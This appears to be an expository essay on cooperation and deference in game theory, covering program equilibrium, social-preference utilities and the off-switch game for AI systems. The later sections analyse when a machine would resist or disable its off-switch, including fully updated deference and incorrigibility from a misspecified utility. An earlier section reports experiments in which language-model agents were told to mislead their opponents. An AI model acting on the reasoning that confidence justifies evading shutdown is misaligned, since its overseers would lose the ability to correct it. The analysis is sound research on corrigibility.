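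Gauthier argues that if it is rational to acquire the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. MacIntosh sets out the argument in these two stages in *Two Gauthiers?*. The usual objection is that the second does not follow from the first. Suppose Column has read Row correctly and decided to cooperate. Row can now get 3 by keeping the bargain or 5 by breaking it, and nothing Row does can change Column's decision. Under expected utility theory, Row should defect, however useful it was to seem trustworthy before Column decided.

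Gauthier accepts that keeping the bargain does not maximise utility at that point. His claim, as summarised in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009), is that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair scheme rather than to take the utility-maximising action. But this changes the standard rule of choice, so it cannot defend that rule. *Morals by Convention* (Chiotis, 2012) adds that Gauthier does not explain how agents come to internalise the disposition. An agent could perhaps change its preferences so that it most wanted to keep its bargains, but then its utilities would no longer be fixed.

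Dispositions can also be hard to read. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often language-model agents broke their commitments in several ten-round games, with every player in a group running the same model. Llama agents broke 98 percent of their commitments in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but only 10 percent in one about a common resource. GPT agents in a public goods game broke 97 percent of their commitments in the first round and 5 percent in the last. Anyone who judged these agents by their record in another game or an earlier round could have been badly wrong.

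### Programs that read each other

A program's disposition is written in its code, which others may be able to inspect. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

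For the dilemma game, Tennenholtz proposed a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both agents submit it, both programs cooperate and each agent gets 3. If Row submits any other program, Column's program defects, which leaves Row with 1 at most. Row therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does Column. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had described similar programs in the 1980s.

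This avoids the objection to Gauthier. Row cannot wait for Column to commit and then defect, because Row would have to submit a different program to defect, and Column's program would defect against it.

People make conditional commitments of this kind without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match their competitors' prices. A seller that cuts its price therefore wins no customers from the others, so the sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense by all charging the monopoly price.

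Tennenholtz also proved a version of the folk theorem for programs that play only once. In the dilemma game, both agents could submit the same program, which makes Column cooperate and Row cooperate with probability 1/2 if the two texts match, and defects if they differ. Row's expected payoff would be 4 and Column's 1.5, the same unequal division as in the repeated game. In the standards game, one pair of matching programs chooses A and another pair chooses B. The agents have to agree on a text before their texts can match, so they still have to negotiate before submitting their programs.

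Comparing texts is also fragile. Two programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other, even if they would otherwise do the same thing. The programs can't solve this by simply running each other to see what they do, because if Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, neither will ever finish.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though this condition seems circular. Let P be the statement that both cooperate.

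1. The code shows that if a proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate. It is therefore provable that if P is provable, P is true.
2. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, states that whenever this is provable about a statement, the statement itself is provable.
3. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

No matching argument leads to mutual defection, because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its logic proves only true statements. A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches. Two copies of FairBot still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high it must be as an open problem.

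Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the other program and found a way to stop the endless loop. With a small probability, Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its action. If the probability is 5 percent, two such programs go through about 20 levels of simulation on average before one cooperates unconditionally, and each level above then copies it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extended the method to many more equilibria. They also showed that simulation cannot achieve all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

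FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste of utility, because FairBot could have got 5 by defecting. Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects.

| | Copy of itself | Same program, written differently | Always cooperates | Always defects |
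|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nearly always defects |

All four depend on seeing the code that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent may be unable to inspect all of the other's code, or the other may change it afterwards. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) considered the case where both agents can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes. They proved, and checked by computer, that the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are then those of the original game. In the dilemma game, that means mutual defection.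 Testing a program on sample cases does not help if the program can distinguish a test from the real game.

### Experiments with visible strategies

Early attempts to run such games went badly. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the three best entrants ignored it and played at random. Language models have since made it much easier to analyse unfamiliar code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 existing programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84 percent with all names replaced by meaningless strings.

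In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for ten-round matches of the dilemma game, with the same payoffs as here. Each program received its opponent's code while it ran. After each match, the agents could read their opponent's program and write a new one for themselves. Each series had ten matches, and the researchers ran ten series. They told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to mislead their opponents where it helped. The cooperative agents lost only a few points to the others.

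The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match. Later programs were simpler and relied more on the record of moves, as tit-for-tat does. Repetition may therefore explain much of the cooperation, and the experiment does not show what visible code would achieve in a single encounter. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which higher-scoring types spread. In the dilemma game, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable.

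Glass used short plain-English documents as strategies instead of code. In each encounter, a language model read both strategies and applied the rules of one of them to decide whether to split 60 units equally or keep them all. Each of the nine strategies was the decider once against every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. The highest score, 59.1, went to a strategy that shared only with those that would share with it. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything came last with 40.4. Two other language models reached the same decision in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

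These scores depend partly on Glass's payoffs, under which a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. They also depend on the judge, a language model. When two strategies will each share only if the other does, sharing and taking are both consistent with their instructions, and the judge chose sharing. A population in which everyone always takes would still be in equilibrium.

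### Cooperation without concern

Models of repetition and binding commitment show that agents with fixed, self-interested utilities can cooperate. The agents need either a long future in which they can observe each other's moves or commitments they can verify. In both cases, they also need a way to choose among the equilibria. These models represent compromise well, as when firms alternate between their preferred standards.

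Agents defer to each other's interests only as part of an exchange. If the chance of another round in the repeated dilemma game falls from 60 percent to 20 percent, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both agents to defect in every round, even though their preferences have not changed and neither thinks any worse of the other. Agents never defer to each other's judgement, because both already know the payoffs.

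PrudentBot shows most clearly how little these agents need to care about each other. When it meets a program that would cooperate with anyone, it defects, getting a payoff of 5 and leaving the other program with 0. Its designers consider this an improvement on FairBot, which it is by the standard of individual rationality.

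## Rewriting an agent's utility to include other people

PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator because its utility function gives no weight to the other program's payoff. The usual fix, which the VNM axioms allow, is for the designer or theorist to add the other agent's welfare to the utility function. The agent then maximises expected utility as before.

### A weight on the other's payoff

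In the simplest version, an agent's utility is its own payoff plus a weight w times the other agent's payoff. A selfish agent has w = 0, an agent that cares equally about both has w = 1, and an envious agent has a negative w. Because this formula adds the two agents' payoffs, the payoffs in our two games now have to be in common units, such as money.

Suppose Column cooperates in the dilemma game. Row's utility is 3 + 3w if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, so Row should cooperate if w is at least 2/3. If Column defects, Row's utility is 5w if it cooperates and 1 + w if it defects, so Row should cooperate if w is at least 1/4. Cooperation is therefore the dominant strategy when w is at least 2/3, and defection is dominant when w is below 1/4.

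If Row is moderately altruistic, giving Column's payoff a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, its best reply is to do the opposite of what Column does. Cooperating with a defector lowers Row's own payoff by 1 and raises Column's by 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator lowers Row's by 2 and raises Column's by only 3. If both agents use a weight of 1/2, the game has two equilibria in which neither randomises, and in each equilibrium, one agent gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

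If Row and Column each care about the other's utility, Row's utility depends on Column's, which depends on Row's, and so on without end. This regress is harmless as long as the weight w that each puts on the other's utility is below 1. Row's utility then equals its own payoff plus w times Column's payoff, all divided by 1 − w². The division only changes the unit, so Row makes the same choices as it would if it put a weight of w on Column's payoff instead of Column's utility.

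In the standards game, Row prefers A to B by 3 − 2 = 1 when it is selfish, and by 1 − w when it gives Column's payoff weight w. The conflict weakens as w rises but disappears only when w reaches 1. Both firms then value either match at 5, so their utilities give them no basis for choosing which one to aim for.

Suppose each firm goes further and adopts the other's payoffs as its own:

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
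|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses B | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

This is the standards game with the roles swapped. Row now wants B and Column wants A, and if each insists on the other's original favourite, both get nothing. If Row alone had adopted Column's payoffs, both would want B. So the firms would first have to agree on which of them should adopt the other's payoffs, which is as hard as agreeing on a standard.

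### Aversion to inequality

The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If an agent gets x and the other gets y, its utility is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. An agent that is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other agent. An agent that is behind and has an α of 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other agent's income by $1.25.

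In the dilemma game, if Column cooperates, Row's utility is 3 if it cooperates and 5 − 5β if it defects, so Row should cooperate if β is at least 0.4. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and −5α by cooperating, so it always defects. When both agents have a β above 0.4, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. The agents no longer have a reason to exploit each other, but they still have to settle on one equilibrium.

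With an α of 1 and a β of 0.6, Row should cooperate only if it is at least 86 percent sure that Column will. Fehr and Schmidt estimate that 40 percent of people have a β of about 0.6 and that the rest have a β of 0.25 or less. Two strangers from such a population would both defect, even if both happened to be among the 40 percent, because neither could be sure enough that the other would cooperate.

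Moving in turn helps here, although it did not when both agents were selfish. If Row moves first and knows that Column has a β above 0.4, even a selfish Row will cooperate, because Column will then cooperate too and Row will get 3 instead of 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose at the same time.

The same preferences can make the standards game worse. If the firms match on B, Row's utility is 2 − α, because it is behind by 1. With an α above 2, Row would rather have no match. If both firms are like this, each sticks to its own standard whatever the other does, and both get nothing. Fehr and Schmidt put about 10 percent of people at an α of 4. Such firms would still agree to let a fair coin choose the standard if a contract bound them to the result, but without a contract the loser would refuse to comply. The formula compares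 only what the firms end up with, so having had an equal chance does not raise the loser's utility.

### Experiments on fairness

Fehr and Schmidt designed their model to explain puzzling results from several experiments. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer almost nothing. But across nine experiments with 875 observations, 71 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the money, and fewer than 4 percent gave less than 20 percent. Responders often refused low offers. In an Indonesian experiment where the sum was worth three months' income, 57 percent of offers were still between 40 and 50 percent.

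In the model, a responder refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter if α is 0.5 and a third if α is 1. A positive weight on the other player's payoff cannot explain these refusals, because refusing leaves both players with less.

It also cannot explain costly punishment. Fehr and Gächter (1996) put people in groups of four, where each unit contributed to a common fund returned 0.4 to every member. The contributor therefore lost 0.6 per unit, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Without punishment, most people were contributing little or nothing by the final round. When the same people could also pay to reduce each other's income, about 80 percent contributed everything in the final round. Most of the punishment came from contributors and fell on those who held back.

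Selfish agents would contribute nothing in both versions, because they would never pay to punish. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people who strongly dislike being behind won't contribute when others might not, if there is no way to punish. When they can punish, they are willing to pay to bring free riders down to their own level, and the threat from even one such person can be enough to keep selfish members contributing.

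Fehr and Schmidt also checked whether one set of preferences could fit several games. They estimated α and β from ultimatum games and applied the results to groups of four like these, but with each unit returning 0.5. Without punishment, cooperation requires all four members to have a β above 0.5, which the estimates predict in fewer than 3 percent of groups. This agrees with the low contributions in most experiments, although Fehr and Schmidt call the test crude. In a market experiment, nine proposers competed for one responder, and within about six rounds the responder was getting nearly everything. The model predicts this for any α and β because no single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so even people who care strongly about fairness may act as if they did not.

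More recent evidence supports the assumption that many people care about others' payoffs. Fehr and Charness (2024) review laboratory and field studies and conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind.

Researchers now apply the same methods to language models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had models play the ultimatum game for sums from 2 to 10, repeating each configuration 100 times. It estimated α from the offers that responders accepted and β from the average offer. The estimate of β is hard to interpret because a selfish proposer who fears refusal also makes generous offers, about a third of the sum in Fehr and Schmidt's calculation.

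A dictator game avoids this problem because the recipient cannot refuse. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes 39 such choices in a set of fifteen tests, some of which also measure concern for the environment.

Using one agent to represent the average person can also mislead. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* gives 0.2 to 0.3 as the typical human β. An agent with that β would always defect in the dilemma game, whereas 40 percent of the people in Fehr and Schmidt's estimate would cooperate if the other player did.

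### What someone has to decide

Experiments can estimate what people's preferences are, but a designer who wants a considerate agent must choose its preferences. VNM theory leaves the designer several decisions:

- Who revises: if only Column has a weight above 2/3 in the dilemma game, a selfish Row gets 5 and Column gets nothing. In the standards game, the conflict disappears if one firm adopts the other's payoffs but returns if both do.
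- By how much: an agent with a weight of 0.6 defects against a cooperator, and one with a weight of 0.7 cooperates. The axioms permit both. Public opinion gives only rough guidance. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people think a model dividing money on someone's behalf should be neither ungenerous nor too generous.
- On what knowledge: suppose Row gives Column's payoff a weight of 0.2 in the standards game. It values A at 3.4 and B at 2.6. If Column can convince Row that B is worth 10 to it instead of 3, Row will value B at 4 and give way.
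- On what scale: if we multiply Column's payoffs by 10, the weight at which Row always cooperates in the dilemma game falls from 2/3 to 1/15. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, Row would never cooperate at all, because mutual cooperation would seem to leave it 27 behind.
- Why the revision lasts: an agent with a weight above 2/3 will cooperate with a persistent defector forever and get nothing. People seem less steadfast. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment without punishment, contributions fell sharply from round to round.

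Someone could answer all these questions for a particular pair of agents. A parent may know roughly how much they value their child's happiness, and two firms may agree to measure everything in dollars. But the answers come from outside the theory, and if an agent's utility function is fixed, hearing a good argument during a negotiation can't change the agent's mind.

### Trickery, sympathy and commitment

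Stirling and Moon (2001), in *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation*, accept that an agent can defer to others by redefining its utilities, but call this "little more than a device to trick individual rationality". The agent still maximises a single function without regard to anyone else's aims, and the designer has chosen that function so that the result looks unselfish. Stirling and Moon argue that this only simulates cooperation and may distort the agent's real motives.

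The charge that this is a trick is fair when a designer gives other people's utility a weight of 0.7 because that produces cooperation, but it is weaker when the weight reflects how much the agent actually cares about them. If a parent's utility rises whenever their child does well, a utility function that includes the child's welfare describes the parent correctly.

But even an accurate revision can go out of date. Suppose Row adopts Column's payoffs because Column prefers B, and Column later switches to A. Row will keep favouring B until someone rewrites its payoffs again. Stirling and Moon point out that the standard theory lets an agent respond to others' choices but not to their preferences. They want agents' preferences to be able to influence each other.

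Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected on different grounds, distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, quotes Sen's example of sympathy, in which knowing about torture makes someone sick. Helping to stop the torture would also relieve that person's own distress, which is why Sen calls such behaviour egoistic in an important sense. Someone acting from commitment would try to stop the torture because it is wrong, even if they expected to feel no better afterwards.

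The same act can come from both, since a person may be upset by torture and also think it is wrong. Peacock concludes that the two differ in the reason for the choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it. Someone may know that helping will make them feel better and still help for another reason.

The weight w represents sympathy well, because Row's utility rises with Column's payoff, but it represents commitment badly. Suppose Row has promised to choose B. A sympathetic Row keeps the promise only if it cares enough about Column's gain, and would break the promise if a third party needed the money more. A committed Row keeps the promise because it promised. We could add a bonus to Row's utility for keeping promises, but then Row should also be willing to break one promise to keep two others, which is not what most people mean by keeping their word.

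*Rational Fools* therefore ends by proposing meta-rankings, which rank a person's preference rankings. A model with meta-rankings can describe someone who prefers A, chooses B, and wishes they preferred B.

### Does utility merely record choice?

The standard reply is that payoffs already include an agent's ethical concerns, as Luce and Raiffa said of the dilemma game. *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality* (Tang and Xu, 2025) describes this conventional view, in which a payoff represents "all-things-considered" preferences. On this view, if Row keeps its promise, keeping it had the higher utility. There is no trick in this, because no one has claimed that utility measures Row's welfare.

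Sen had anticipated this reply. If we define a preference as whatever someone chooses, then an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen called this "a remarkably mute theory", because it explains behaviour by preferences and defines preferences by behaviour.

A theory that rewrites utility to include other people still rules out inconsistent choices. Someone who chooses x over y and immediately afterwards chooses y over x has no stable ranking of the two. But Sen notes that inconsistency is hard to test for. A person who orders fish on Monday and meat on Tuesday may simply like variety, and one who switches after a year may have changed their tastes.

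Suppose that in the dilemma game, Row learns Column's move before choosing its own. Row could then respond in four ways, and the table compares which responses three versions of the theory allow.

| Row's response | Any utility function | Weight w on the other's payoff | Fehr and Schmidt's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Allowed | Allowed, if w is below 1/4 | Allowed, if β is below 0.4 |
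| Always cooperates | Allowed | Allowed, if w is above 2/3 | Ruled out |
| Does the opposite of Column | Allowed | Allowed, if w is between 1/4 and 2/3 | Ruled out |
| Copies Column | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed, if β is above 0.4 |

If the utilities can be anything, every response is rational, and we learn only what Row's utilities must have been by observing its choices. The theory makes predictions once someone adds a claim about what the agent cares about and keeps that claim fixed across games. Fehr and Schmidt did this when they used ultimatum games to predict contributions to a common fund. Their formula can be tested, and its predictions sometimes fail. They acknowledge that people also care about intentions, which the formula leaves out. A theorist could save it by treating "getting less by accident" and "getting less through malice" as different outcomes, but if theorists added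 such a distinction after every failure, no evidence could count against the theory.

So the reply preserves expected utility theory but removes most of what it seemed to imply about cooperation. The theory still rules out inconsistent choices between lotteries, and we can still use it to derive equilibria from payoffs. But we can no longer use it to determine whether a real situation is a dilemma game until we know how the agents will behave in it.

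The reply is also of little use to a designer. An economist can observe people's choices and infer their utilities, but a machine that does not exist yet has made no choices. Its designer must write the utilities first and decide how much Column's interests or a promise should count. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that a record of choices does not separate the influences behind them. A person who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and a machine that learned from their choices could not distinguish the two.

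Part of the difficulty is that one ranking is used to represent several things. Sen doubts that a single ordering can represent a person's interests, their welfare, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. Tang and Xu propose predicting behaviour from an agent's full payoff function but judging how well off the agent is by a second function that leaves out distortions such as jealousy. This helps only if someone can say what counts as a distortion, and the agent's choices alone do not determine that.

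In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality* (2005), Sen went further than in the earlier essay. He argued that people can reasonably follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals include concern for others. A driver may let another car in because it is the other's turn, without adopting the other driver's journey as a goal. We can always find a utility function that fits this behaviour, but it would describe a goal the driver does not have.

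### Preferences worth adopting or faking

An agent that can revise its own utility may have selfish reasons to do so. Suppose an ultimatum responder could choose its α, and a selfish proposer would see the choice. The proposer would offer just enough to avoid a refusal, so the responder would get nothing with an α of 0, a third of the money with an α of 1 and 44 percent with an α of 4.

By its new utility function, however, the responder has gained nothing. At an offer of α/(1 + 2α), its dislike of being behind exactly cancels the value of the money, so accepting is no better than refusing. The responder is better off only by its old utility function. It would do better to fake the preference and enjoy the money. But faking α means threatening to refuse money it actually wants, which raises Ellsberg's problem of how to make a threat believable.

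Alternatively, an owner can keep its own preferences and delegate to an agent with different ones, such as a program that refuses low offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* found that people did not object to models that respond to others' offers and enforce fairness, so the public may accept such agents.

An envious player also gets a larger share in Nash's bargaining solution. Tang and Xu consider two players who have $100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Two ordinary players get $50 each. If one of them instead values a deal at its own share minus half of the other's, the solution gives that player $67 and the other $33. The envious player gets more because it has less to lose if bargaining breaks down.

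A considerate negotiator, by contrast, does worse. If Row alone gives Column's payoff a weight of 1/6 in the standards game, Nash's solution changes from a fair coin to B for certain. With a weight of −1/4 instead, the solution is A for certain. So each firm does better, in its original payoffs, by being somewhat envious, whatever the other does. If both adopt a weight of −1/4, the solution is a fair coin again. Two agents merging into one would have similar reasons to misreport what they want.

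The more envious the players are, the fewer divisions both will accept. The jealous player in Tang and Xu's example will refuse anything under a third of the money. If each player subtracted the other's full share from their own, no division could leave both better off than no deal. Tang and Xu also recount, from the founder's side, the end of a Chinese AI start-up. An investor with 20 percent of the shares first asked for 80 percent of the company for one yuan, then wanted to take the valuable assets and leave the founder with the debts. The founder filed for liquidation in October 2024, and by the founder's account everyone lost. The investor may have been spiteful, greedy or bluffing, and the founder could not easily tell which.

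An agent can also gain from a kinder preference. In the dilemma game with Row moving first, a selfish Column gets 1, because Row expects it to defect. A Column known to dislike being ahead, with a β above 0.4, gets 3. Gauthier's constrained maximiser benefits from its reputation in much the same way, but this Column needs no new rule of choice, because it prefers to cooperate when Row does. A Column that only pretends to have this preference gets 5, because Row cooperates and Column then defects.

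## Deferring because another knows better: the off-switch game

An agent can defer to another's judgement without caring about the other. Suppose that one of the two standards in the standards game will soon become obsolete and be worth nothing to either player. Each standard is equally likely to become obsolete, and only Column knows which one will. If Row commits to A, it gets 3 half of the time, so it expects 1.5. If it waits and copies Column, who will choose the surviving standard out of self-interest, it gets 3 or 2 with equal probability, so it expects 2.5. A selfish Row therefore defers, because Column knows which standard will survive.

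*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the machine's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is.

### The gain from waiting

The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine has three options:

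- Act at once without consulting the person, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

A person who chooses correctly allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). If the machine doesn't wait, it has to choose before it knows U, so the most it can expect is the larger of E[U], the expected value of U, and 0. The gain from waiting is the difference:

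E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from deferring is never negative, because for any U, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. The gain is positive whenever the machine thinks U could be positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that can act on it.

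Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. On average, acting at once yields 2, switching off yields 0, and waiting yields 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The gain of 4 over acting at once is the expected harm that the person prevents, 0.4 × 10.

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which equals 6 − 10e. This falls to 2, the expected value of acting at once, when e is 0.4. A machine that acts at once is wrong 40 percent of the time, so it should defer only to someone who is wrong less often.

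This simple comparison works because both kinds of mistake are equally bad. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which they aren't. An assistant thinks that booking a certain hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking would be a mistake 10 percent of the time, but an unwanted booking loses 5 on average, while wrongly rejecting a good one loses 45. Booking at once yields 40 on average and waiting yields 40.5 − 41e, where e is the user's error rate, so the assistant stops deferring once e exceeds about 1.2 percent.

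People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included this in a second version of the game, in which the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting pays if the machine is very uncertain and the person's decisions depend closely on U. It doesn't pay if the machine is confident and the person often overrules it for no good reason. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends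 on only five statistics.

A designer could make the machine defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but the machine would then be worse at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### What the result assumes

The argument for waiting needs three conditions: the machine and the person share one utility function, the machine is uncertain about it, and the person is a good enough judge. The basic game also has only one round, and asking is free. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* examines what happens without these last two assumptions. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a machine learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them. A corrigible machine is one that lets people correct it.)

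Suppose the game has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The machine proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down. The machine has a reason to disobey, because it could stay on and propose the other action in the next round. The problem disappears if the person can also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the machine on. The machine can then infer from an order to shut down that nothing else it could do is worthwhile.

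If asking takes time and effort, the best policy is to act without asking when the answer is fairly clear. A household robot that asked permission before picking up every mug would be safe but almost useless.

### When the machine becomes certain

The main objection to the off-switch game is that the machine has less reason to defer as it learns. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.6 to 0.99, acting at once yields 9.8 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10e. The machine then defers only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time. Once it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge.

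Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that the machine may also resist being switched off while it is still uncertain about U. It can keep running, learn what the person wants by observation, and then act on that. Suppose that in the example the machine could disable its switch and work out U from the person's past behaviour. It would expect 6, compared with 6 − 10e from waiting, so any chance of human error would be a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation of their game, in which the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what else the machine can find out, as well as on how accurate its uncertainty is.

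Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Once the machine learns that the colour is red, it no longer has a reason to listen to people, even though they never wanted the paperclips.

Making the uncertainty permanent would not help. The machine has a reason to defer to people only if their behaviour is evidence about U, and it can learn from that evidence. Arbital adds that a machine that can never resolve its uncertainty averages over the possibilities. In the example, it would value the action at 2 and go ahead.

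One reply is that deference should fade if the machine has learned correctly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants. The second robot can do better when people sometimes give bad orders. In simulations, it became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

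This reply depends on the machine having the right model of what people might want. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a machine choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50. A programming error has reversed a sign, so the machine treats the risky action as worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain which, but both values are greater than 1, so no order from the person can change its choice. If 10 percent of machines have this error and the two possibilities are equally likely, the person loses 50 in 5 percent of cases. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than the 2 that the person could gain at best. Programming the machine to obey any order to shut down makes the person's expected payoff positive again, but only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the person could give the order.

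Milli and colleagues found that some modelling errors are safer than others. A robot obeys too little if its model omits something people care about, but it becomes more obedient if the model includes irrelevant features. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

Stuart Russell, who helped to devise the game, defended the approach in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that finding a rule for learning human values is much easier than writing the values down, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress, but replied that a machine will still resist shutdown if the rule leads it to the wrong utility function. Neth adds that if people's answers can be misleading, whether the machine defers depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences,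 which are presumably as hard to specify as the preferences themselves. The objection therefore seems right about what the game can guarantee. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer only while the machine remains uncertain, and designers need something else to protect them from their own mistakes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design in which deference doesn't depend on the machine's uncertainty. The machine gets +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off, and these scores are weighted so heavily that no gain from the task can outweigh them. It therefore waits however certain it is and however bad the person's judgement is. In the example, if the person is wrong 70 percent of the time, waiting yields −1, which is worse than switching off. Nayebi proves that a machine can be corrigible without benefiting people,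 and adds the assumption that the person stops the machine whenever its action seems worse than shutdown. Such a machine defers because its designer gave deference a high value, much as a designer might give other people's payoffs a weight of 0.7.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game the person knows everything that matters, which is unlikely if the machine has better sensors or has read more of the code. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side some private information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and a machine has obtained a piece of code to do it. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the machine knows whether the code is of an old or a new type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs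 for both:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, the person must decide from the version alone. The person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2 and stop it on version 1, which yields 1 on average. If the machine instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75, because the person no longer stops old code on version 1, where it is worth 3. So even with a shared goal and a perfectly rational person, the machine should not always defer.

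If the machine could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could make every decision and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can decide alone. When neither side does, giving the person more information doesn't always make the machine defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the exact version raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33 but makes the machine defer less often.

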